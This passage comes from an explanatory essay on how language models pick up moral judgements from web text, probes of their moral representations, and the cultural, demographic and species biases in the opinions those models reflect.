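With that help, the direction worked on new material. In 966 pairs of statements from ETHICS, such as shooting at a paper target and shooting at a person, it gave the more acceptable statement the better score 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers also used it to filter the output of GPT-2, a text-writing model from 2019, by removing possible next words that made a sentence score badly. This cut the share of prompts that led to at least one extremely offensive continuation from 9.8% to 1.2%.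 This is close to using common opinion as a brake, since the direction blocked bad continuations and GPT-2 wrote the rest.

These models are now of historical interest, because BERT is very small by current standards and users can ask modern models moral questions directly. But the studies showed early on that a program could recover some moral judgements from text that nobody had labelled for that purpose.

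### Morals from old books

If text contains its writers' morality, text from another century should yield different judgements. In the 2020 paper, Schramowski and colleagues retrained their sentence encoder on several text collections and compared how the versions ranked the same 125 phrases. The collections included British Library books from the sixteenth to the nineteenth century, news from 1987 to 2009, and a mixture of religious texts and the constitutions of 193 countries.

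Some differences look reasonable. "Go to church" ranked 11th with the religious and constitutional texts and 57th with nineteenth-century books. "Go to work" came second with news from 2008–09. But many results are hard to believe. With books from 1510 to 1699, "torture my friend" was the third-best act. "Divorce a rich wife" came first with eighteenth-century books, while "divorce my wife" came third from last with nineteenth-century ones. Trusting a machine rose from 121st with eighteenth-century books to 13th with nineteenth-century ones.

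The paper's rankings do not support its statement that all the collections show killing people to be extremely negative. "Kill people" ranked 122nd with nineteenth-century books, 75th with the oldest books and 67th with the religious and constitutional texts, which is about the middle of the list.

These rankings are poor evidence about the past, partly because retraining started from an encoder that had already learned from modern web text, so each version mixed old and modern text. The researchers also ranked phrases that never occurred in a collection. "Travel to Germany" ranked second in the version retrained on religious and constitutional texts, though none of them mentions travelling to Germany, so its rank must have come from the earlier training or from loosely related sentences. The collections also ranged in size from 107,000 sentences of news from 1987 to 231 million sentences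 from nineteenth-century books.

A better test would be to train a model from scratch on text from a single period and compare its judgements with other evidence of what people believed at the time. If a model trained only on American books and newspapers from before the Civil War rated helping a slave escape as wrong, that would be good evidence that unlabelled text preserves the commonsense morality of its period.

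### Letting a model label its own examples

In a January 2026 study, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei produced labels without chosen verbs or human verdicts. They used base models and Internal Coherence Maximization, a method other researchers had published in 2025. The program gives a base model a list of claims, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", and labels each one true or false.

1. The program picks a few claims and labels them at random.
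2. It takes another claim, or one it has already labelled, and proposes a label for it.
3. If the new label contradicts another, the program tries the consistent combinations. It cannot, for example, keep both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A".
4. It calculates a score for the whole set of labels and keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, so that a bad start does not trap the search.
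5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has labelled the list.

The score has two parts:

score = sum of log P(label | claim, all the other labelled claims) − penalty for contradictions

P is the probability that the base model gives to a label, given the rest of the list. Suppose one set of labels for three claims has probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. Their natural logarithms add up to −0.43. If changing one label lowers the probabilities to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.5, the total falls to −2.81. The program chooses the first set because a higher total means that the labels are easier to predict from one another.

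Alizadeh and colleagues tried this with four models released in 2024, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. On 2,024 claims from the Norm Bank, the labels found by the search matched people's verdicts at least 81% of the time with every model. When the researchers asked the base models directly, the smallest Llama model did only slightly better than guessing and the largest reached about 75%. The search was also more accurate than the chatbot versions of the same models.

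The gains on ETHICS varied with the type of question.

| Questions | Model | Asked directly | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense morality | Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 67% | 96% |
| Commonsense morality | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 65% | 86% |
| Utilitarianism | Mistral, 7 billion | 49% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 52% | 60% |
| Utilitarianism | Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 76% | 82% |

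Mistral rose from 67% to 96% even though the search added no moral information. The model must already have had the information it needed, and the direct question did not elicit it.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the weaker results on utilitarianism to the difficulty of weighing consequences for several people. But their example only requires judging which of two afternoons is more pleasant, one in which a little brother giggles during hide-and-seek or one in which the game tires him out enough to take a nap. That judgement takes emotional knowledge, which the Hokkaido researchers expected to find in abundance on the web. The smaller models may be able to identify wrong acts but not to judge how much somebody enjoyed an afternoon.

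The researchers also tested whether models affirm human rights equally for 213 groups of people. The base models made errors on 12.0% of the statements, the chatbots on 9.9% and the search on 4.1%. These results are hard to interpret because some statements say that a group *has* a right, which may not be true in practice. One of them says that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country, and a model that labels it false may be describing North Korea correctly. All the models made fewer errors when the statement said that people *should have* the right, as one would expect if some of the errors were accurate descriptions. The search also rewards labels that predict one another, so it could easily do well by affirming the same right for every group.

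### Does a model need a moral textbook?

Alizadeh and colleagues argue that models already have much of the ability to make moral judgements and that researchers can draw it out, whereas Jiang and colleagues hold that models need a moral textbook. The two groups' results conflict less than their stated positions do.

Delphi's results show that training on verdicts improved a model of its time. Models without this training may still have had the knowledge, since GPT-3 did much better after seeing a few examples.

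The 2026 results show that a base model can reproduce most people's verdicts on everyday cases without a separate collection of labelled examples. On the Norm Bank, three of the four models did slightly better after training on labels they had produced themselves than after training on people's labels. This is strong evidence that such a collection isn't necessary for everyday cases. It can still help, since training on people's labels gave the best results on some parts of ETHICS.

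It is less clear where the models got their knowledge. The Norm Bank and ETHICS had been public for years when developers trained these models, so the training text may have included some of the test items and their answers. Even if it didn't, it probably included many forum arguments about similar cases. The models may therefore have learned moral judgement from the writing of millions of people who weren't trying to teach it. This would support Rzepka and Araki's original idea, though ruling out memorisation would require a test on newly written cases.

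Mistral's 96% is also weak evidence about harder questions, because ETHICS leaves out cases on which people disagree. A more basic limitation is that the method rewards coherence, and a prejudice can be coherent. If a model had learned only from writers who thought that women should not vote, the labels "women should not vote" and "women should not stand for parliament" would predict each other very well, so the search would keep both. Rawls also wanted judgements to fit together, but he first selected the judges and allowed principles to overrule their judgements. Alizadeh and colleagues say that people still need to check the results.

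### How models arrange moral categories

Other researchers have looked inside the models instead of at their answers. As a model processes a sentence, it calculates lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier trained on these numbers to detect, for example, whether the sentence concerns loyalty. The probe's learned weights form a direction, like the moral direction in BERT, and researchers can compare directions by cosine similarity.

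In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained probes on three base models from the Allen Institute for AI, the largest with about 7 billion parameters. The probes found a direction in each model for each of six categories from Moral Foundations Theory: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The similarities between these directions would be close to 1 if a model represented only a general notion of morality, and close to 0 if it represented the categories as unrelated.

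The moral categories had an average similarity of 0.26 in the main model, compared with 0.013 for six non-moral concepts, including tense, grammar and topic. The model therefore distinguishes the moral categories but also represents something they have in common. This may be morality or the emotional charge of the sentences, since betrayal and cruelty are upsetting as well as wrong. Reblitz-Richardson mentions the emotional explanation but did not test it.

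The arrangement appeared early in training. The average similarity was 0.06 before training, peaked at 0.34 after 5,000 steps, and then declined slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000. The model had no labels for loyalty or fairness, so it must have learned these distinctions while training to predict text.

Moral Foundations Theory divides the six categories into those that protect individuals (care, fairness and liberty) and those that hold groups together (loyalty, authority and sanctity). The models showed no sign of this division, and the most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, one from each set. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the arrangement reflects patterns in how people use moral words more than the psychologists' scheme. This is plausible, because the models learned only from text, but he did not measure those patterns in the corpus. His test for the division was also too weak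 to rule it out. There are only ten ways to split six categories into two sets of three, so even a perfect result would have had a one-in-ten chance of arising by luck.

He also trained probes on dilemmas, such as a nurse who gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours of agony. On average, the directions for the two conflicting categories accounted for only about 12% of a dilemma's direction, and they contributed about equally. He suggests that the model represents the conflict itself before any verdict. But he trained the probes only to distinguish dilemmas from neutral sentences, so they would not have detected a verdict even if the model had one.

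In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. They built directions for five moral categories from short scenarios and tested them on Reddit posts that people had labelled. Every base model separated all five categories from posts about ordinary social norms, though sometimes only slightly.

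They then tested whether the models use these directions. When they added a direction to a model's activations as it answered a moral questionnaire, its answers shifted towards the matching category, and subtracting the direction had the opposite effect. This worked reliably for 68 of the 70 combinations of model and category. This test gives better evidence than a probe alone, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses.

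Further training strengthened the structure for care in one Llama model and for sanctity in Mistral, and weakened the structures for all five categories in one Qwen model. Yu and colleagues conclude that moral structure comes from learning to predict text and that later training selectively changes it.

Developers now use this later training to teach written principles. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) sets out how Claude models should act and explains why, and Anthropic uses it in training. Such a document can refer to honesty or harm without defining them from scratch, because both concepts already appear in millions of ordinary sentences in the model's earlier training text.

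## Whose opinions web text records

A language model that learns moral judgement from ordinary text learns it from the people who wrote the text. Their opinions can differ from those of the whole population for several reasons.

*Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) points out that the least developed countries are also the least connected, so web text will contain little from the people who live there. Among people who are online, some write far more than others. Researchers then filter the text, removing whatever they consider harmful and sometimes, as with ETHICS, the cases on which raters disagree. Societies have different ideas of what is harmful, so a filter can favour one society's views. A program that reports only the majority's verdict leaves out everyone who disagrees, and gives the same answer whether the majority is 55% or 95%.

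### When frequent writers outvote everyone else

Suppose 20% of a town's residents write 80% of the posts about whether it is acceptable to vacuum at nine in the evening. These frequent writers, who perhaps work late, are more likely to approve than other residents.

| | People | People who approve | Posts | Posts that approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent writers | 200 | 160 (80%) | 800 | 640 |
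| Everyone else | 800 | 320 (40%) | 200 | 80 |
| Whole town | 1,000 | 480 (48%) | 1,000 | 720 (72%) |

Most people in the town disapprove, but 72% of the posts express approval, which meets the Hokkaido program's two-thirds rule. Collecting more posts from the same writers would not change this.

Counting each author only once would help a little. If 200 of the less frequent writers wrote one post each, there are 400 authors, and 240 of them (60%) approve of vacuuming. That is still a majority, because the other 600 inhabitants wrote nothing.

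### Who writes and who rates

In a 2014 paper, Rzepka and Araki doubted that Japanese bloggers represent their society, but they also hoped that machines would be fairer than people because machines do not ignore inconvenient viewpoints. Even a program that treats every posted viewpoint fairly cannot consider those that nobody has posted.

Collections of verdicts have a similar problem. In *Assessing Moral Judgment by Large Language Models*, Clausen, Kutuzov and colleagues surveyed 45 datasets for testing models' moral judgement. They list 27 of these as related, and most of the 27 go back to three collections built from Reddit posts and crowd work. A developer who tests a model on several of them may think that several groups of people agree with the model, when much of the material has the same origin.

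Clausen and colleagues, citing publications from 2021 and 2024, describe Reddit's users as a biased sample, mostly young men in North America. The readers who vote on "Am I the Asshole" may be a different mix from Reddit's users as a whole.

The judgements in the Norm Bank came mainly from educated, white crowd workers in the United States. Jiang and colleagues had no direct access to these workers and took this description from the original datasets' papers, where available. The effect shows in some of Delphi's answers. Delphi classed eating with your left hand in India or Sri Lanka as "normal", though people there consider it unclean and offensive. It did better on kissing as a greeting, which it classed as normal in France and rude in Vietnam.

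### Comparing models with whole populations

Atari and colleagues asked one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey, which interviews representative samples of adults in many countries. They collected 1,000 answers to each question and compared them with the answers of 94,278 people in 65 countries. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and Uruguay, while people in Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among those whose answers differed most from the model's.

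They also measured how well the model's answers matched the average answers in each country. For 49 countries, they could compare this match with an existing measure of cultural distance from the United States. The correlation was −0.70, so the model generally resembled people less the more their culture differed from American culture. Cultural distance accounts for about half of the variation in the match across countries (0.70² = 0.49).

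The match was also better in countries where more people use the internet (a correlation of 0.69), but income per head was a stronger predictor (0.85). Internet access therefore seems to explain only part of the difference.

The model's common sense followed a similar pattern. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person can pair hair with beard because both are kinds of hair, or hair with shampoo because shampoo is used on hair. Westerners tend to choose the first pairing more often than people elsewhere. Across 20 such questions, the model's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

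Newer models still lean the same way. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) gave ten personal dilemmas to versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, with users from ten countries, and scored 840 answers against the World Values Survey. On average, the answers were 0.76 points more individualist on the study's scale than the population of the user's country. The gap was 1.85 for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. Japan was the exception at −0.43, because the models' answers matched a traditional stereotype of Japan more closely than they matched Japanese people's recent survey responses.

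The bias can persist in models built in other countries. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) compared Chinese and American models with participants from both countries and reported that the Chinese models still reflect American values.

Models also understate how much people disagree. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that when models were asked to answer as a "typical person", their answers resembled those from Catholic European countries and varied much less than real people's answers do. A model could match a country's average answer without showing that a third of its people think otherwise.

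These differences may come from people's ratings of chatbots' answers as well as from web text, because developers use those ratings to train the chatbots further. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research that used American opinion polls and found that models with this training leaned towards the views of liberal, well-educated Americans with high incomes.

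### Moving away from the average American

Models also differ from Americans as a whole. Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, asked 21 models to rate 116 short descriptions of bad behaviour from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). He compared their ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans from a 2015 study.

The models ranked the kinds of wrongdoing in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they were harsher than people about cruelty, unfairness and restrictions on liberty, and more lenient about disloyalty, disobedience and degrading acts. According to Moral Foundations Theory, liberals differ from conservatives in the same way. The models and people differed most on loyalty, for example over an employee who jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year.

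For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average. This is the opposite of what one might expect if models simply absorbed the average opinion in their training text. Kirgis suspects that later training is responsible. Developers deliberately encourage honesty, and he suggests that loyalty often conflicts with it. His data cannot settle this, and he calls the results preliminary. He tested only two to six models from each company, and Americans' own views may have changed since 2015.

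A model's growing distance from public opinion is a problem if the model is meant to predict what Americans think, but not necessarily if it is meant to make good moral judgements, because the public may be wrong.

### The same question in another language

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models in six languages. In a later version of the study, which includes models from 2026, they used moral dilemmas that speakers of each language had judged. A model answering in Hindi, for example, had to match the majority of Hindi-speaking raters.

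| Language | F-score against that language's own raters |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

The models may understand Hindi less well than English, so their Hindi results don't necessarily show that they apply English speakers' morals to everyone else. If a question has two equally common answers, a model that always gives the same one has a weighted F-score of about 0.33. The Hindi score is so low that many of the models' answers may have depended little on what the dilemmas said.

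Another result points to language skills. On questions that Chinese annotators had judged, the models did best in Russian translation, and they did slightly better in English than in the original Chinese.

Farid and colleagues then traced one model's answers back to its public training text. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers were in passages that exactly matched the training text, and the figure was similarly low in other languages. Most of the matching web pages were in the language of the answer, including 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. The model seems to have drawn on text in the language of each answer without copying much of it. The researchers acknowledge that a match does not prove that the page influenced the verdict.

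In *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, Jinnai (2024) separated the language of the training examples from the nationality of the people who judged them. He trained three Japanese models on verdicts from either JCommonsenseMorality or ETHICS, using each dataset in its original language and in translation. The ETHICS raters live in the United States, Canada and Britain. The table gives the models' accuracy on new Japanese verdicts.

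| Training verdicts | CALM2 | llm-jp | Swallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 42.9% | 56.8% |
| Japanese raters, in Japanese | 78.4% | 75.8% | 78.1% |
| Japanese raters, translated into English | 67.7% | 70.3% | 76.3% |
| English-speaking raters, translated into Japanese | 49.1% | 63.2% | 75.5% |
| English-speaking raters, in English | 53.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |

All three models learned more about Japanese morality from Japanese people's verdicts in English than from foreigners' verdicts in Japanese, though for Swallow the difference was under one point. The foreigners' verdicts still helped two of the models a good deal, presumably because Japanese people and foreigners agree about most everyday acts.

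In a separate experiment, Jinnai trained CALM2 on general conversations, using a scoring model that had learned mostly from English and Spanish messages. CALM2's accuracy rose from 55.6% to 72.1% on Japanese verdicts but fell from 75.4% to 61.2% on the English-speaking raters' verdicts, although Jinnai writes in the paper's conclusion that both improved. If the training had passed on English speakers' values, accuracy on the English-speaking raters' verdicts should have risen. CALM2 had probably become better at following instructions in Japanese and, as Jinnai suggests, worse at English.

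### Do all groups have the same rights?

A model can agree with most people on most questions and still be prejudiced against particular groups. To test Delphi for this, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that every group should have every right and counted any answer that disagreed as an error.

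Delphi made errors on 1.3% of the statements, or about 105 of them. It made none about gender or sexual orientation, but its error rate was 6.07% for groups defined by social and economic status, such as poor and homeless people. These groups appear in 6% of the statements but account for more than a quarter of the errors.

Delphi also made some errors about wealthy people and beautiful people. Jiang and colleagues suggest that writers seldom mention such advantages except to draw attention to privilege. If so, these errors are another effect of reporting bias.

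The errors became much rarer when the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right".

| Model | "Have" | "Should have" |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Delphi+, trained on corrected answers | 0.7% | 0.1% |

Some of the errors with "have" were probably accurate descriptions of the world. For example, a model may agree with the statement that a group is "arbitrarily arrested, detained, or exiled" because it has learned from news reports that this happens to people in a certain country. "Should have" is about what people are entitled to, and many writers who report that a group lacks a right also say that the group ought to have it.

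About 85% of Delphi's errors disappeared with the new wording. The remaining errors, some of them about homeless people and people from North Korea, are better evidence of prejudice. The distinction matters because a robot might learn from the web that people often take homeless people's belongings, but it must not conclude that it is allowed to take them too.

When Alizadeh and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, average error rates ranged from 4.1% to 12.0%. Their search for coherent verdicts produced the lowest rate, but it helped least with religion, sexual orientation and gender identity. Delphi's error rate was lower, at 1.3%, though the two groups presented the statements to their models differently. Delphi's training included examples chosen to counter prejudice, so its result gives some support to the idea that models benefit from a moral textbook.

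### Correcting an unrepresentative sample

Rzepka and Araki hoped that text in several languages would act as a "safety valve". Asking a language model the same question in several languages is a poor substitute for such text. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, asking questions in a country's own language made Claude's answers more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist, but did not change GPT-5.4's. Yu and colleagues also warn that a Western bias may persist in multilingual settings.

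Searching blogs by people in other countries is more promising, because the opinions are their own. But it still misses people who do not blog, and a program then needs a rule for how much weight to give each country's opinions.

Reweighting deals with this by giving each post a weight equal to its group's share of the population divided by its share of the posts. In the town, the frequent writers are 20% of the people and wrote 80% of the posts, so each of their posts gets a weight of 0.25. Everyone else's posts get a weight of 4. The weighted number of approving posts is then

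640 × 0.25 + 80 × 4 = 480

out of 1,000, which is the correct 48%.

The correction makes the result less precise, because it now depends heavily on the 200 posts with the larger weight. A standard formula for the effective size of a weighted sample divides the square of the total weight by the sum of the squared weights:

1,000² / (800 × 0.25² + 200 × 4²) ≈ 308

The 1,000 posts are therefore worth about 308 equally weighted ones, even if they are independent.

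Reweighting also requires knowing which group each writer belongs to, and many bloggers are anonymous. It cannot represent groups that have written nothing, and for other groups it assumes that the people who post think like those who do not.

*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* proposes a related method, in which a model answers questions in the role of many imaginary people whose values match the range found in a real survey. The method depends on that survey, so the opinions no longer come from the web alone. It could still be useful for questions that were not in the survey.

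A program could also report how opinion is divided instead of giving one verdict. For the town, it would report that 48% approve of vacuuming at nine, and the robot could then ask its owner or wait until morning. This takes little extra work and shows minority opinions, but the percentage's accuracy depends on the sample, and without reweighting the program would report 72%.

Without help, language models may not give good estimates of the percentage of people who hold each opinion. Farid and colleagues cite research from 2026 in which models reproduced people's judgements more readily when people agreed than when they were divided. A robot most needs to know how opinion is split when people are divided.

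### Animals

Even a perfectly representative sample of people would leave out animals. Most people accept eating meat, and farmers slaughter more than 70 billion land animals a year. Many philosophers think this majority view is wrong, and they use the term "speciesism" for giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species.

In *Speciesism in Natural Language Processing Research*, Takeshita and Rzepka (2024) assume that similar interests, such as avoiding pain, deserve equal weight. This departs from Rzepka's 2005 proposal that machines should imitate millions of people. Takeshita and others had earlier found that Wikipedia's writers usually refer to an animal as "which" or "that", but use "who" relatively often for dogs and cats. Takeshita and Rzepka also searched a large archive of research on language technology and found 2,380 results for "racism", 1,690 for "sexism"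 and five for "speciesism", so researchers who check models for prejudice have rarely looked for speciesism.

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, tested 17 models on 1,003 statements such as "I love my new leather jacket made from genuine pig skin". On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They classified 49% of the statements about fur as morally wrong, compared with 28% of those about meat. This difference fits Western customs, since many countries restrict fur while meat is an ordinary food.

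The researchers had decided in advance that every statement was speciesist and did not ask people to judge the same statements, so the 34% does not show whether the models' answers are more or less speciesist than the public's views. On a separate questionnaire, the models' answers were slightly less speciesist than people's, but when the choice was between saving one human and saving several animals, the models were more likely than people to choose the human.

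When asked to write freely, the models often justified harming farmed animals but refused to justify harming other animals. This matches fairly closely what many people in Western countries accept. More representative text would probably not change the pattern much, so a designer who thinks the majority is wrong about pigs would have to give the model a principle that overrides the majority's view.
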